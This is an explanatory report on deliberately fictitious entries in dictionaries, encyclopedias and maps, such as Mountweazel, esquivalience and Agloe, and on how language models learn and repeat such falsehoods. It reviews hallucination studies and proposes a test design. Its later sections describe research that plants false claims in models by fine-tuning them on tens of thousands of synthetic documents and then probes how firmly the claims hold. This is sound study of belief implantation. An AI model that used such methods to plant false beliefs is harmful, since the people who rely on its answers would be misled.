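# What language models learn from deliberately fictitious entries in reference works

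## Fictitious entries and the ways a language model can meet them

Dictionaries, encyclopedias and maps sometimes contain entries that their editors made up. The best-known example is a short biography in the 1975 edition of the *New Columbia Encyclopedia*. It describes Lillian Virginia Mountweazel, an American photographer born in Bangs, Ohio, in 1942. According to the entry, she turned from fountain design to photography in 1963 and made celebrated portraits of the South Sierra Miwok, a Native American people, in 1964. Government grants then paid for photo-essays on New York City buses, Paris cemeteries and country mailboxes. The mailbox pictures were exhibited abroad and published as a book, *Flags Up!*, in 1972. She died in an explosion in 1973, aged 31, "while on assignment for Combustibles magazine".

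There was no such person. *Esquivalence and Other Mountweazels* (2005), an article on the etymology site Wordorigins, gives the full text of the entry and identifies the magazine's name as the clue that it was fake. In the podcast episode *Mountweazel* (Zaltzman, 2015), Eley Williams, who was finishing a doctorate on fake dictionary words, said the invented woman had to be interesting but not too interesting. Only readers who stop at the entry can notice its puns. In August 2005 the humorist Henry Alford used the surname as a common noun in *The New Yorker*, and "mountweazel" now means a fictitious entry in a dictionary or encyclopedia.

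Mountweazels are useful for studying language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they are false statements in good sources. In the huge collections of text that models learn from, good sources and true statements mostly go together.

### What counts as a fictitious entry

In this report, an entry is fictitious if it was false when the makers of the reference work added it and they knew it was false. It still counts as fictitious if it later comes true. In the 1930s, two mapmakers scrambled their initials into "Agloe" and marked a village of that name on a map of New York State. Somebody later built an Agloe General Store on the spot, and the county came to treat the place as real.

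Plain errors don't count as fictitious entries, because the people who make them don't know the entries are false. In 1931 the chemistry editor of *Webster's New International Dictionary* sent in a slip reading "D or d", meaning that the letter can stand for density. The staff read it as a single word, and the 1934 edition listed "dord" as a noun meaning density. Philologists call this a ghost word, a term Walter Skeat introduced in 1886. *Nihilartikel*, a World Wide Words article on names for fake entries, reserves the term for editors' and printers' mistakes, though journalists often use it for deliberate inventions too. Ghost words spread much as traps do, and other dictionaries kept printing "dord" for years after Webster's editors had caught it.

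*Appletons' Cyclopædia of American Biography*, published in six volumes between 1887 and 1889, is a harder case because someone knew that some entries were false. According to Dobson (1993), in *The Spurious Articles In Appleton's Cyclopaedia of American Biography*, "some contributor" managed to insert articles on people who never existed. The publisher paid contributors by length, and the editorial staff checked articles only for form. This arrangement let through an entry on Rudolf Ingulf von Köln, a merchant who supposedly discovered gold in California, published a cosmography of America in Vienna and ranked among the best German sculptors of his century (Jackson Williams, 2021, *Appletons' Cyclopaedia and a Mysterious Literary Hoax*). The botanist John Hendley Barnhart exposed the first 14 fictitious entries in 1919, and the known total has since reached 146. Scholars have suggested two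 contributors as the culprit without settling on either.

The editors of *Appletons'* were deceived too, so these lives are a hoax on the encyclopedia and not fictitious entries in the strict sense. A model trained on the text would have no way to tell a hoaxer's invention from an editor's, because they look the same on the page. But editors can look for a false entry in other people's books only if they know it is false.

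Writers of labelled fiction also knowingly write things that are false, but they tell the reader. Borges's story "Tlön, Uqbar, Orbis Tertius" is about an encyclopedia article on an imaginary country, and it misleads nobody who knows it is a story. But the label can be separate from the text. Jackson Williams published a biography of an invented Restoration scholar, Roger Trosse, on his blog and confessed a week later in another post. The online Encyclopedia of Arkansas runs a spoof entry each April Fools' Day, with the date as its only warning. In 2014 a professor complained that the entry on Elija Caesar Swann had the wrong picture, and the staff told him to check his calendar. When text is gathered in bulk for training, it can easily lose such a warning.

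A language model can also produce false entries on its own. In LLMpedia, a research project, models write encyclopedia articles using only what they learned in training. Its article on *The Allusionist*, the podcast that interviewed Williams, dates the show's end to 2022, but the podcast's own site lists later episodes. Nobody planted this error, which researchers call a hallucination. Hallucinations complicate any test of models on fictitious entries, because a false answer about Mountweazel may not come from the encyclopedia. A chatbot that describes her as a sculptor from Vermont is inventing those details, whereas one that mentions *Combustibles* has almost certainly been exposed to some text about the entry.

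### Traps and jokes

Among fictitious entries, "esquivalience" has the best-documented origin. The *New Oxford American Dictionary* defined it in 2001 as "the willful avoidance of one's official responsibilities". The entry had the usual parts, including a tentative derivation from the French *esquiver*, to dodge, and made-up examples of use. In one example, preserved in a post on the language forum Wordcraft (2005), teammates chide a woman called Bovich for her esquivalience. The second edition kept the word. When a rumour spread that the dictionary contained a fake entry under E, Alford drew up a shortlist of six and showed it to lexicographers. Most of them picked the right one, but the other candidates included "electrofish" and "eurocreep", so oddity alone did little to identify the fake.

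Erin McKean, the dictionary's editor-in-chief, explained the entry in an email to the lexicographer Paikeday, who forwarded it to a linguists' mailing list as *Fw: "esquivalience" is out* (Paikeday, 2005). Her colleague Christine Lindberg had invented the word, and the dictionary included it to catch copyists. McKean was thinking more of "online pirates" than of rival lexicographers, though she added that even the pirates did not really worry her. She thought the entry could also show lexicographers which books copy word lists blindly, so that they could stop treating those books as evidence. She said she would delete the word now that it had been "outed", but that she might have to put it back in a few years because people had begun to use it.

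Esquivalience is therefore a trap, an item planted so that its appearance elsewhere will reveal copying. Mapmakers use false street details in the same way. A 2002 map of Manchester labels Dickinson Street as Philpott St. Other maps add a bend to a real road or draw a main road as a lane, which is less likely to mislead drivers than a nonexistent street. According to the Goethe-Institut's *Fictional Entries and Spy Words*, the Dutch company Tele Atlas invented Moat Lane in north London for its maps, and the street appeared in Google Maps because Google was legally using Tele Atlas's data. A trap that turns up elsewhere shows that copying took place, but not whether the copier had permission, a question that courts have addressed.

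A trap doesn't have to be false, either. The lyrics site Genius mixed straight and curly apostrophes in some of its song texts so that they spelled "Red Handed" in Morse code. In 2019 it revealed that it had found the pattern in Google's search results. The pattern was unique to Genius, but the lyrics were correct. This will matter when a language model does the copying, because the owner of a text can mark it without lying to readers.

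Other fictitious entries are jokes. In 1996, *Der neue Pauly*, a German encyclopedia of the ancient world, included an article on "apopudobalia", a supposed Roman sport resembling football. German scholars call such an entry a *Nihilartikel*, or "nothing article", and a handbook quoted by World Wide Words places apopudobalia in an established tradition of slipping them into serious works. The medical dictionary *Pschyrembel* describes a rock-eating animal, the stone louse, under the scientific name *Petrophaga lorioti*, after the humorist Loriot, who created it. When the publisher dropped the entry in 1996, readers protested, and it returned the next year with a longer text that covers the animal's supposed role in the fall of the Berlin Wall. Some accounts say the stone louse also began as a copyright trap, but a publisher trying to catch copiers would not draw attention to a fake entry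 this way.

Claims about motive deserve some suspicion. McKean's email comes from the editor responsible, but few other entries have evidence that good. For Mountweazel, an editor of the encyclopedia remarked that planting a fake to catch competitors was a tradition, and later writers have repeated this with growing confidence. They also disagree about who wrote the entry. The blog Skeptophilia (2023) credits Alford, who was reporting on it thirty years later. The website Word Smarts names Karen Tweedy-Holmes, a humanities editor at the encyclopedia whose mother was called Virginia. The detail makes this believable, but the site gives no source. Williams found that often nobody knows who made up a false word or why.

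### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

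The measure of error in this process is the loss. For a text of N tokens it is usually the average

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. Take the last line of the Mountweazel entry, and treat the magazine's name as one token for simplicity. A model that has never met the entry might give "Combustibles" a probability of one in a thousand after "while on assignment for", which contributes about 6.9 to the sum. If training has raised that probability to one half, the contribution falls to about 0.7. An unusually low loss on an unlikely phrase is thus a sign that the model has seen the text or the fact before. It has to be unusual by comparison with something, though. Any competent model predicts "York" after "New", and that is no evidence about what it has read.

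The training loss has no term for truth, so a model gets the same credit for predicting a sentence about the fictitious Mountweazel as for predicting one about the real Mussorgsky or a line from a novel. Text carries cues about where it comes from, such as the clipped style of an encyclopedia, and a model can use them to predict better. Experiments are needed to find out whether these cues amount to anything like a sense of which sources deserve belief.

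Repetition also affects how well a model learns a passage. A passage that appears once in the training data usually leaves a faint trace, but the model may be able to recite one that appears hundreds of times. Developers therefore commonly remove repeated text before training, a step called deduplication. This may reduce fifty identical copies of a dictionary entry to one, but it will keep most of fifty articles that describe the entry in different words.

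Pretraining produces a model that continues text. To make it answer questions, developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that reward it for responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. These later stages involve far less text about the world. They mainly change how the model uses what it has already stored, such as whether it responds with a guess or "I don't know", and whether it identifies a famous fake word as fake.

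Retrieval, unlike training, leaves the model's weights unchanged. When the user asks a question, a search system fetches documents, and the program adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model can then repeat a statement that was not in its training data, but it may be unable to do so once the document is no longer in its input.

### Four routes from an entry to an answer

The most obvious way for a fictitious entry to reach a chatbot's answer is through the reference work itself, if that work was in the training collection. The entry then appears without warning among thousands of true entries in the same style. Some books are much more likely to be included than others. Anyone can download the whole of *Appletons'* from the Internet Archive. The esquivalience entry shipped with Apple's Mac OS X 10.4, whose built-in dictionary, as Gruber (2005) noted, was the *New Oxford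 American*, but a program that gathers web pages would not find it in an operating system file. Developers seldom publish a full list of what they train on, so outsiders can rarely check.

A model can also meet a fictitious entry through copies. Esquivalience appeared on Dictionary.com, which credited it to *Webster's New Millennium Dictionary of English*, a work from the site's own publisher. The final entry in Rupert Hughes's *Music Lovers' Encyclopedia* of 1903 was "zzxjoanw", supposedly a Maori drum, although Maori has no z, x or j. According to World Wide Words, at least two popular books on etymology cited the word seriously. In 1968 a publisher reprinted *Appletons'* without correcting it. Copies present the falsehood as fact, just as the original does, and seem to confirm it independently. They also make a model's sources harder to trace. A model that defines esquivalience correctly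 may have learned the definition from Dictionary.com without being trained on any page of the Oxford dictionary.

For famous entries, most of the available text probably comes from articles that reveal the entry as false. Word Smarts reports no known use of the Mountweazel biography in serious research, whereas many articles expose it and new ones still appear. The lexicographer Dent (2026) wrote about "the impostors lurking in our reference books" in *Ghost towns and ghost words* as recently as June 2026. An entry exposed in this way is an unmasked entry, and a model trained on the web has, in effect, been told that it is false. If the model reports that Mountweazel never existed, that is not evidence that it detected the fabrication from the encyclopedia entry itself.

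Many articles that expose fictitious entries, however, present the invention as fact before correcting it. The Irish Times' *The life and times of Lillian Virginia Mountweazel*, a notice of a Dublin exhibition about her invented life, opens with her career as plain fact, as do the Goethe-Institut's article and the post on Skeptophilia. When a model learns to predict those opening sentences, the correction comes only later in the text. Some corrections also contain errors. The Goethe-Institut's article says the dictionary's editors admitted in 2015 that esquivalience was invented, but they did so ten years earlier, and the Wordorigins article attributes dord to the wrong Webster's. Some people also keep the joke going. netwars' *Esquivalience* (2023), a column that also tries the word on a chatbot, reports that the novelist Charles Stross had challenged other writers to use it until it became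 real. If a novelist does so, the novel adds a sentence to the available text in which esquivalience is an ordinary English noun.

The last route is a page that the system fetches at answer time. The answer then depends heavily on which page the search returns. A chatbot that retrieves the Skeptophilia post may correctly report that Mountweazel is an invention but wrongly add that Alford invented her, regardless of what it learned in training. Retrieval can also find text written after training ended, so a falsehood that someone posts in the morning can be in an answer by the afternoon. LLMpedia's mistaken date for the end of a podcast is also on the open web, where a search system can find it and the next collection of training text may include it.

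Even a simple answer like "esquivalience means shirking one's duties" could have come by any of these routes. Turning off retrieval rules out one of them. The other three are much harder to separate for historical entries, because nobody controlled how often each version appeared or who copied it. So most of the firm evidence comes from experiments in which researchers invent a fact and decide exactly where to include it in a model's training data or input.

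## What models say about known fictitious entries

The published evidence on historical entries consists of a few questions Wendy Grossman asked ChatGPT in February 2023 and reported in her netwars column. She asked whether "esquivalience", the Oxford dictionary's trap word, was a real word. ChatGPT correctly replied that it was made up and not standard English, but credited it to Adam Jacot de Boinod and his book *The Meaning of Tingo*. Grossman searched the book's text and didn't find the word. When she suggested the real inventor, Christine Lindberg, ChatGPT brought up the singer-songwriter Christine Lavin before settling on Lindberg. When Grossman later asked the original question again, ChatGPT credited the comedian Adam Rifkin.

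ChatGPT probably produced the name Lavin because Grossman's prompt had just included the name Christine. Its eventual agreement on Lindberg is no better as evidence, because the answer was already in the conversation by then. Grossman recognized this, writing that she had only given the program a different prompt.

Grossman also asked ChatGPT about "wox", which the humorist Gelett Burgess defined in 1914 as a state of placid enjoyment. His book was openly a collection of invented words, so wox isn't a fictitious entry, but the answers went wrong in a similar way. ChatGPT replied that it had come across the word and speculated about its origin. Once Grossman mentioned Burgess, it named the right book but gave a wrong definition, "to make fun of, to poke fun at".

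Nobody appears to have published a larger test of historical entries since then, or any test of them on the models of 2026. A current chatbot may well get everything right if asked Grossman's question, but we would learn very little from that.

### Why famous entries are poor tests

When Grossman asked ChatGPT about esquivalience, the word had been publicly known to be fake for more than seventeen years. ChatGPT may have called it made up because its training text included articles that did so, or because it had no information about the word. *How Many Words Does ChatGPT Know?* (Martínez, Merino-Gómez and colleagues, 2023) tested the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 Turbo on 91,168 words from the dictionary of the Real Academia Española, Spain's language academy. The model answered no for about 20% of the words when asked whether it knew their meaning, and for 50 to 60% when asked whether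 the word was correct, or valid, or in the academy's dictionary. Results may differ in English, but a model that rejects half the words in a genuine dictionary will also reject many fake words without recognizing them as fake.

The wording of the question matters in newer models too. They make fewer errors when asked whether a term exists, as in Grossman's "Is it a real word?", than when asked what it means. The closest large study, *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), tested 21 models on nonexistent terms and names, made by recombining pieces of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry", for example, became "entermolecule chemistry". Six models were given the full set of more than 60,000. They treated the terms and names as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and supplied a meaning 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. The gap was wider for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which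 was tested on a smaller sample of terms. It accepted under 3% of them when asked about existence and defined 35% when asked for a meaning.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their rates varied widely, with Gemma 3 inventing answers to 73.3% of the questions and Llama 3.1 to 7.3%. The effect of the wording is a more useful finding than the percentages, which can't be assumed to apply to the chatbots of December 2026.

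Results on newly invented terms are also a poor substitute for results on famous fakes. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared familiar and newly invented falsehoods in 21 open models. Each prompt opened with 100 statements, either from well-known fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") or about things invented for the study, and then asked whether a true statement was correct. After reading the new inventions, models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had previously accepted. Familiar fiction generally had a smaller effect. Although Bikini Bottom is labelled fiction and Mountweazel was a trap, Mountweazel is now probably closer in familiarity to Bikini Bottom than to a word that no one has ever written about.

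Another way to test detection is to show the model the entry itself. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) does this with Wikipedia articles, prompting the model to label each one a hoax or real from its text alone. For a mountweazel, this would measure whether the model can tell from the writing that the entry is fake. It wouldn't measure what the model stored in training, unless the entry was famous enough for the model to recognise it.

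### Five kinds of answer

Models give at least five kinds of answer about fictitious entries, and these have different causes. Scoring a reply like the one Grossman got only as right or wrong leaves out most of what is interesting about it. The examples below are invented, except for the third, which summarizes ChatGPT's answer from 2023.

| Kind of answer | Example | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|
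| Repeats the entry as true | Esquivalience is the shirking of one's duties. | The dictionary, a copy, a novel that uses the word, or a lucky guess |
| Reports it as fictitious | It is a trap word that Christine Lindberg invented for an Oxford dictionary. | An article that exposes the entry |
| Gives the right verdict with invented details | It is a made-up word from *The Meaning of Tingo*. | A half-stored article, or a tendency to reject odd words |
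| Makes up an unrelated meaning | It is the rank just below a squire. | A guess from the look of the word |
| States that the word is unknown | I can't find a meaning for this word. | No exposure, or later training that discourages guessing |

A reply that gives the right verdict but invents details would pass under most scoring schemes, so the error is easy to miss. Jung and Gonen counted every refusal to answer as a success, then checked 64 of the refusals by hand. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific factual claims about related things. Eleven of those 23, or about one in six of the refusals checked, included information that was false or referred to something that doesn't exist. ChatGPT's first reply to Grossman would probably have counted as a success under their scheme.

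When a model repeats the entry as true, the result is also ambiguous, because the model may have inferred the meaning from the word itself. In *GPT Perdetry Test*, Malkin, Lanka and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-3, an early large model, to write dictionary definitions for newly invented words, and its definitions were plausible and agreed with human judgments. People and models both infer much of a word's meaning from its parts. A model trained on some French could recognise *esquiver* in "esquivalience" and arrive at "avoidance" without having seen the entry.

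Wrong guesses of this kind can also look like knowledge. Martínez and colleagues found that ChatGPT explained *lavacaras*, a Spanish word for a flatterer, as a basin for washing the face, which is what its two halves suggest. They also tried a few invented words, including "seglo", which ChatGPT defined as "century", the meaning of the real word *siglo*. They suggested that later work test a proper set of false words to see whether the model had learned errors from its training text.

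### Agloe, New York

Answers about Agloe, the mapmakers' invented village, are harder to score because the name later became attached to something real. Longtime residents dispute the usual story that a general store stood there. They say there was only a fishing lodge, which new owners renamed Agloe Lodge. The company that bought it, Agloe Lodge Farms, filed incorporation papers in 1930, which fits accounts that date the invention to the 1920s better than those that date it to the 1930s.

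If a model answers that Agloe is a hamlet in Delaware County, it has repeated the trap, although the name still appeared on maps in the 1990s. The answer that no such place ever existed probably comes from an article exposing the trap, and it omits the lodge that later took the name. A good answer would be that mapmakers invented the village, that at least one real business later used its name, and that it never became a settlement in the ordinary sense. In 2014 the United States Geological Survey added the place to its database of names as "Agloe (Not Official)", which is about as good as any short answer.

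A model that mentions the disputed store may be wrong about the history of the Catskills, but it didn't invent the detail, which appears widely on the web. Whoever sorts the answers must therefore check doubtful details against what people have written about the entry as well as against the facts. Otherwise they would count a mistake the model copied as one it invented. They must also check names, since a model could easily confuse Otto G. Lindberg, one of the two mapmakers, with the Lindberg who invented esquivalience.

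Existing tests of geographical knowledge aren't designed for a case like Agloe. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to testing map traps. It asks a model to choose between real and fabricated places, such as Haidian Library in Beijing and an invented Silver Spoon Cafe, and counts choosing the café and rejecting the library as different kinds of error. But a language model made up the fabricated names after being asked for realistic ones, and none had appeared on a map. A model that chooses Agloe may have learned the name from a map instead of just guessing badly. The hamlet of Agloe was invented but the lodge was real, so a fair question has to give a date and ask about the village and the building separately.

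### How often a model invents a meaning

A model's definition of a trap word is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same model makes up definitions for other obscure words. *Examining Chat GPT with nonwords and machine psycholinguistic techniques* (Vitevitch, 2025) offers a rough figure. In June 2024, Vitevitch asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, to define 52 English words that have dropped out of use, with no other instructions. He took two words for each letter from a published collection of such words. He left out any whose parts reveal their meaning, such as "biblioklept" for a book thief, which removes most lucky guesses.

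ChatGPT defined 36 of the 52 words correctly, or 69%. It replied that another 11 didn't seem to be recognised words. Its definitions of the other five didn't match the books. Three of these involved foreign words or places. For example, it defined "wangary", an old word for soft and flabby meat, as a real town in South Australia. It made up the other two definitions. "Flothery" means slovenly but trying to be showy, and ChatGPT defined it as light, airy or fluffy. "Tantrels" are idle people, and ChatGPT defined them as troublesome youngsters.

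The model failed to define 16 of the 52 words correctly, and it gave some other definition for five of those 16, or 31%. This rate is more relevant than the two inventions in all 52 words (under 4%), because a model has no need to invent a meaning for a word it can define. With only 16 words, the underlying rate could lie anywhere from about 11% to 59%. Still, it is high enough that a confident definition of an unknown word should not be surprising.

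ChatGPT correctly defined 36 of the extinct words. Where data were available, the tested words had typically peaked in print in the mid-nineteenth century, and Vitevitch found no significant difference in peak date between those ChatGPT defined and those it didn't. So a model can learn the meaning of a word that hardly anyone has used for 150 years, and it might similarly learn a trap word from a widely copied dictionary. The comparison is limited, though, because an extinct word was once ordinary and may appear in many old books, while a trap word may have only one source.

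### A fairer test

A fair test would start with fictitious entries that nobody has exposed. Only publishers can supply these, and they would have to trust the researchers with them. Forty would be a comfortable number, but one dictionary is unlikely to contain that many, so several publishers might need to pool their lists.

The test also needs 40 rare but real words from the same books, to measure how often a model that labels trap words as fake also mislabels equally obscure real words. Jung and Gonen found that models respond to rare real terms much as they do to nonexistent ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of term, the rates at which models declined to answer about rare and nonexistent terms had a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.32 for common and nonexistent terms. The models that declined most often on invented terms also tended to decline more on real ones.

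The third list is 40 newly invented words. The researchers write a definition for each but never publish it, so a model can only match it by guessing. For a fair comparison, these definitions must be as easy to guess as the trap words' definitions. If half the trap words have a French root that hints at the meaning, about half the new words should have one too. The researchers could check this by asking people who haven't seen the definitions to guess them, then comparing how often they are right on each list.

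Confirming that a made-up word is new takes some work. *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that practically every reasonably short string of Latin letters already appears somewhere on the internet. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) points out that supposedly made-up words in psychology experiments may not be new even if dictionaries don't list them, so one has to check the training data. That is impossible for most commercial models. As a substitute, Jung and Gonen searched a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens and discarded any term that appeared even once in any of four capitalization patterns. The collection ends in 2023, so they could still have missed later coinages.

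Retrieval has to be off when testing what a model learned in training. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often leads commercial chatbots to decline questions about invented terms, probably because the search finds nothing. A search for a trap word might find the dictionary page, in which case the answer wouldn't show whether the model had learned the word in training.

The researchers should ask about each word in a fresh conversation and without hints, once for its meaning and once for whether it exists. People who don't know which list a word came from would then sort the replies into the five kinds. A downloaded model would be safer to test, because the operator of an online chatbot may keep the questions and train on them. The list works only once, because publishing the words reveals that they are fictitious.

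### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a model defines 12 of the 40 planted entries as the dictionary printed them, and that its answers match the secret definitions for 2 of the 40 new words. That makes 14 matches among 80 words. If having been printed made no difference, any 14 of the 80 words would be equally likely to be the ones that matched. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would then put 12 or more of the 14 among the planted entries:

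p = Σ C(40, k) × C(40, 14 − k) / C(80, 14), summed over k = 12, 13 and 14

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The sum is about 0.003. The test is one-sided, which is appropriate because the researchers predicted in advance that the planted entries would get more matches.

Such a result would be good evidence that the model's training data included at least some of the planted definitions. Based on the results for the new words, lucky guesses would account for matches on about 5% of entries, or two in 40, so about ten of the 12 matches would need another explanation. The test can't identify which ten, or show whether the definitions came from the dictionary, a copy or one page that listed a dozen of the words.

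The p-value is reliable only if the new words are a fair match for the old ones and the researchers ran just one test. If the planted entries were easier to guess, that would account for some of the gap. If the researchers tried 20 models and reported only the best result, a p of 0.003 would be much less impressive, since the chance of getting at least one such result by luck alone is about 6%.

A match would not show that the model treats the word as real in any wider sense, because it may only have memorized one string of words as the continuation of another. The model's replies about whether the words exist would help a little to settle this. If it rejected 10 of the 40 planted entries as fake, but also 9 of the 40 rare real words, the ten correct rejections would not be evidence that it can tell invented words from rare ones. If it rejected 25 of the planted entries and still only 9 of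 the real words, that would suggest it can detect some inventions without having read that they are false, since no article exists from which it could have learned this. The researchers would then want to find out which clues it had used, perhaps an odd derivation or the lack of any other source.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. If the model matched only 3 of the 40 planted entries, the dictionary might be missing from its training data, or it might be included but with each trap word appearing too few times for the model to reproduce its definition. The rare real words can't show which explanation is right, since the model may have learned them from other sources. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need to know how many times a made-up fact must appear in the training data before a model can repeat it.

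## How a made-up fact is learned and when a model treats it as true

How often a made-up fact must appear before a model can repeat it depends on what counts as repeating it. A model may complete the phrase "while on assignment for" with "Combustibles magazine" because it has stored that string of words. It may also answer a question that shares no phrase with the entry, such as which periodical employed the photographer who died in a blast in 1973. Or it may treat Mountweazel as a real person, including her in a list of American photographers of the 1960s and, if a user objects, repeating that she existed.

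A model can recite an entry without having the other abilities, so researchers have to test each one separately. Nearly all the experiments below used facts that the researchers invented or altered, one used true facts, and none used historical entries.

### Repetition, wording and forgetting

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked step by step how a model learned individual facts. They used OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training data and copies saved partway through pretraining. The researchers resumed training from these copies and added short passages, written by GPT-4, about invented things such as the fortieth government of Mars. In one condition, each passage appeared once. In the other two, it appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase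 each time. Each step covered 2,048 sequences of text, so a repeated passage made up about one sequence in 200,000 during this period.

After each step, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the key words in a set of test sentences. Some were copied from the passage, some reworded it, and some required the model to combine several of its statements. The probability jumped soon after each exposure to the passage, then fell until the next one. The jump was largest for copied sentences and smallest for those that combined statements. The model therefore learned a fact when these small gains added up faster than it lost them.

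Word-for-word repetition produced bigger jumps than paraphrase on all three kinds of sentence, but the gains faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two conditions had reached similar levels. Paraphrasing also nearly closed the gap between copied and reworded sentences, which suggests varied wording makes a model less dependent on one phrasing.

Forgetting followed a regular curve. Let ℓ be the log probability of the tested words. The share of the gain that remains t steps after the last peak is

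R(t) = [ℓ(t) − ℓ(before the first exposure)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)]

and it fell roughly as

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a × log(t₂ / t₁)

where a larger a means faster forgetting. The model loses about as much of the gain between steps 100 and 200 as it does between steps 1,000 and 2,000. For copied sentences, in the seven-billion-weight model partway through pretraining, a was 0.25 after identical repetitions and 0.21 after paraphrases.

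If this curve continues down to zero, there is a longest gap between exposures that still lets a model build on what it gained from the last one. Chang and colleagues call this gap the learnability threshold. When exposures are further apart than this, the model starts again from nothing each time, however long training lasts. They extrapolated the threshold from the fitted lines, and they expect its true value to vary with factors such as how many related facts the training text contains. The seven-billion-weight model gained more from each exposure than the one-billion-weight model, so the much larger models of 2026 may need fewer exposures. More pretraining did not increase the gain from each exposure.

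A model can also learn to recite a text without learning to recall the facts in it. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, had GPT-4o outline 100 invented events and write about each of them as news, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text, then gave them multiple-choice questions about the events, keeping only those that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the relevant document. When they had tried training data that was 50% or 100% fiction, the models memorised the documents but got no better at predicting related ones.

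In another condition, the models trained on the outlines, which were structured lists of the people, places and events. They soon memorised most of the outlines but improved less on the questions than models trained on the varied documents. This is relevant to dictionaries because an entry is much closer to an outline than to a news story. However, there were far fewer outlines than documents, so the models trained on each one many more times. The smaller improvement may therefore be due to the format, the repetition or both.

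The models also improved on questions about events they had never trained on, almost as much as on questions about events they had. GPT-4o's inventions probably resemble one another, so a model that has read some of them gets better at guessing the rest. Similarly, a model that has read many mountweazels might guess the sort of detail an unfamiliar one would contain, which is another reason to compare its answers about them with its answers about made-up entries that nobody has published.

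### What a single printing would leave

Suppose a trap word appears in only one dictionary, and that dictionary appears once in the training data. Going by the OLMo results, the model's probability for the exact definition would rise a little when it trained on that page, and its probability for a reworded definition would rise less. Both gains would then shrink through the rest of training. Unless the page came near the end of training, the model would probably answer a question about the word with a guess or "I don't know".

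Copies change this, and their wording matters. Reworded copies mostly survive deduplication, and OLMo also forgot reworded text more slowly. A website that rewrites the definition of "esquivalience" may therefore teach it to a model more effectively than one that copies it verbatim, even though the trap was meant to catch verbatim copying.

### Three tests of belief

A model may be able to recall a claim without relying on it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured "belief depth", or how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary training. "Belief" here describes behaviour and internal signals, and does not assume that the model is conscious.

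They tested three properties:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim in related work? A model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F, for example, had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment.
- **Robustness.** Does the model keep the claim under pressure? The researchers told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
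- **Internal representation.** Does the claim look like a true statement inside the model? The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones.

The main experiments implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using three methods. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote. The second was AlphaEdit, which directly changes selected weights to replace one association with another. The third was fine-tuning, which meant training the finished model further on documents that treat the claim as true.

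For the fine-tuning, a language model expanded each claim into a description of a world where the claim was true, with causes, consequences and supporting research. It then wrote and revised 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web documents and put a short marker at the top of each synthetic document. Without these two steps, the fine-tuned model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. One model mentioned an ALS drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy.

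The 24 claims fell into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Claims | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less use in tasks, and the model often dropped the claim under criticism |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | The model used the claim and mostly kept it, but a strict probe could pick it out |
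| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | The model used and kept the claim, and the strict probe missed three of five |
| After the cutoff | 5 | Assad's forces crushed an uprising in December 2024 | The strict probe missed all five, though the original model often found these claims plausible already |

The last grade is the hardest to interpret. Its published list even includes the attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, which really happened.

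Prompting did well on generality but poorly on robustness. One false claim was that Kansas voters had passed an anti-abortion amendment in August 2022; they rejected it. When the prompted model was told that it had learned something false, it gave the correct result. The model trained on documents repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, and in the debate it gave reasons why such a narrow win could have immediate effects. AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often changing one consequence of a claim and leaving the others unchanged.

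Claims learned from documents usually lasted, but not in every situation. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Longer reasoning made little difference in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model tested on six claims. Its reasoning switched between treating a claim as true and treating it as false in at most about 10% of cases. The claims were at least as firmly established in larger models as in smaller ones, although all these models dated from 2025 or earlier.

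The strict probe came from a separate experiment on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims, added 20 true facts they had not implanted, then trained the probe on 59 of these topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probe may have picked up on words such as "surprising" and "unexpected", which appeared far more often in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web pages, so the model doesn't necessarily reject a claim that the probe flags as false.

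### From 40,000 documents to one entry

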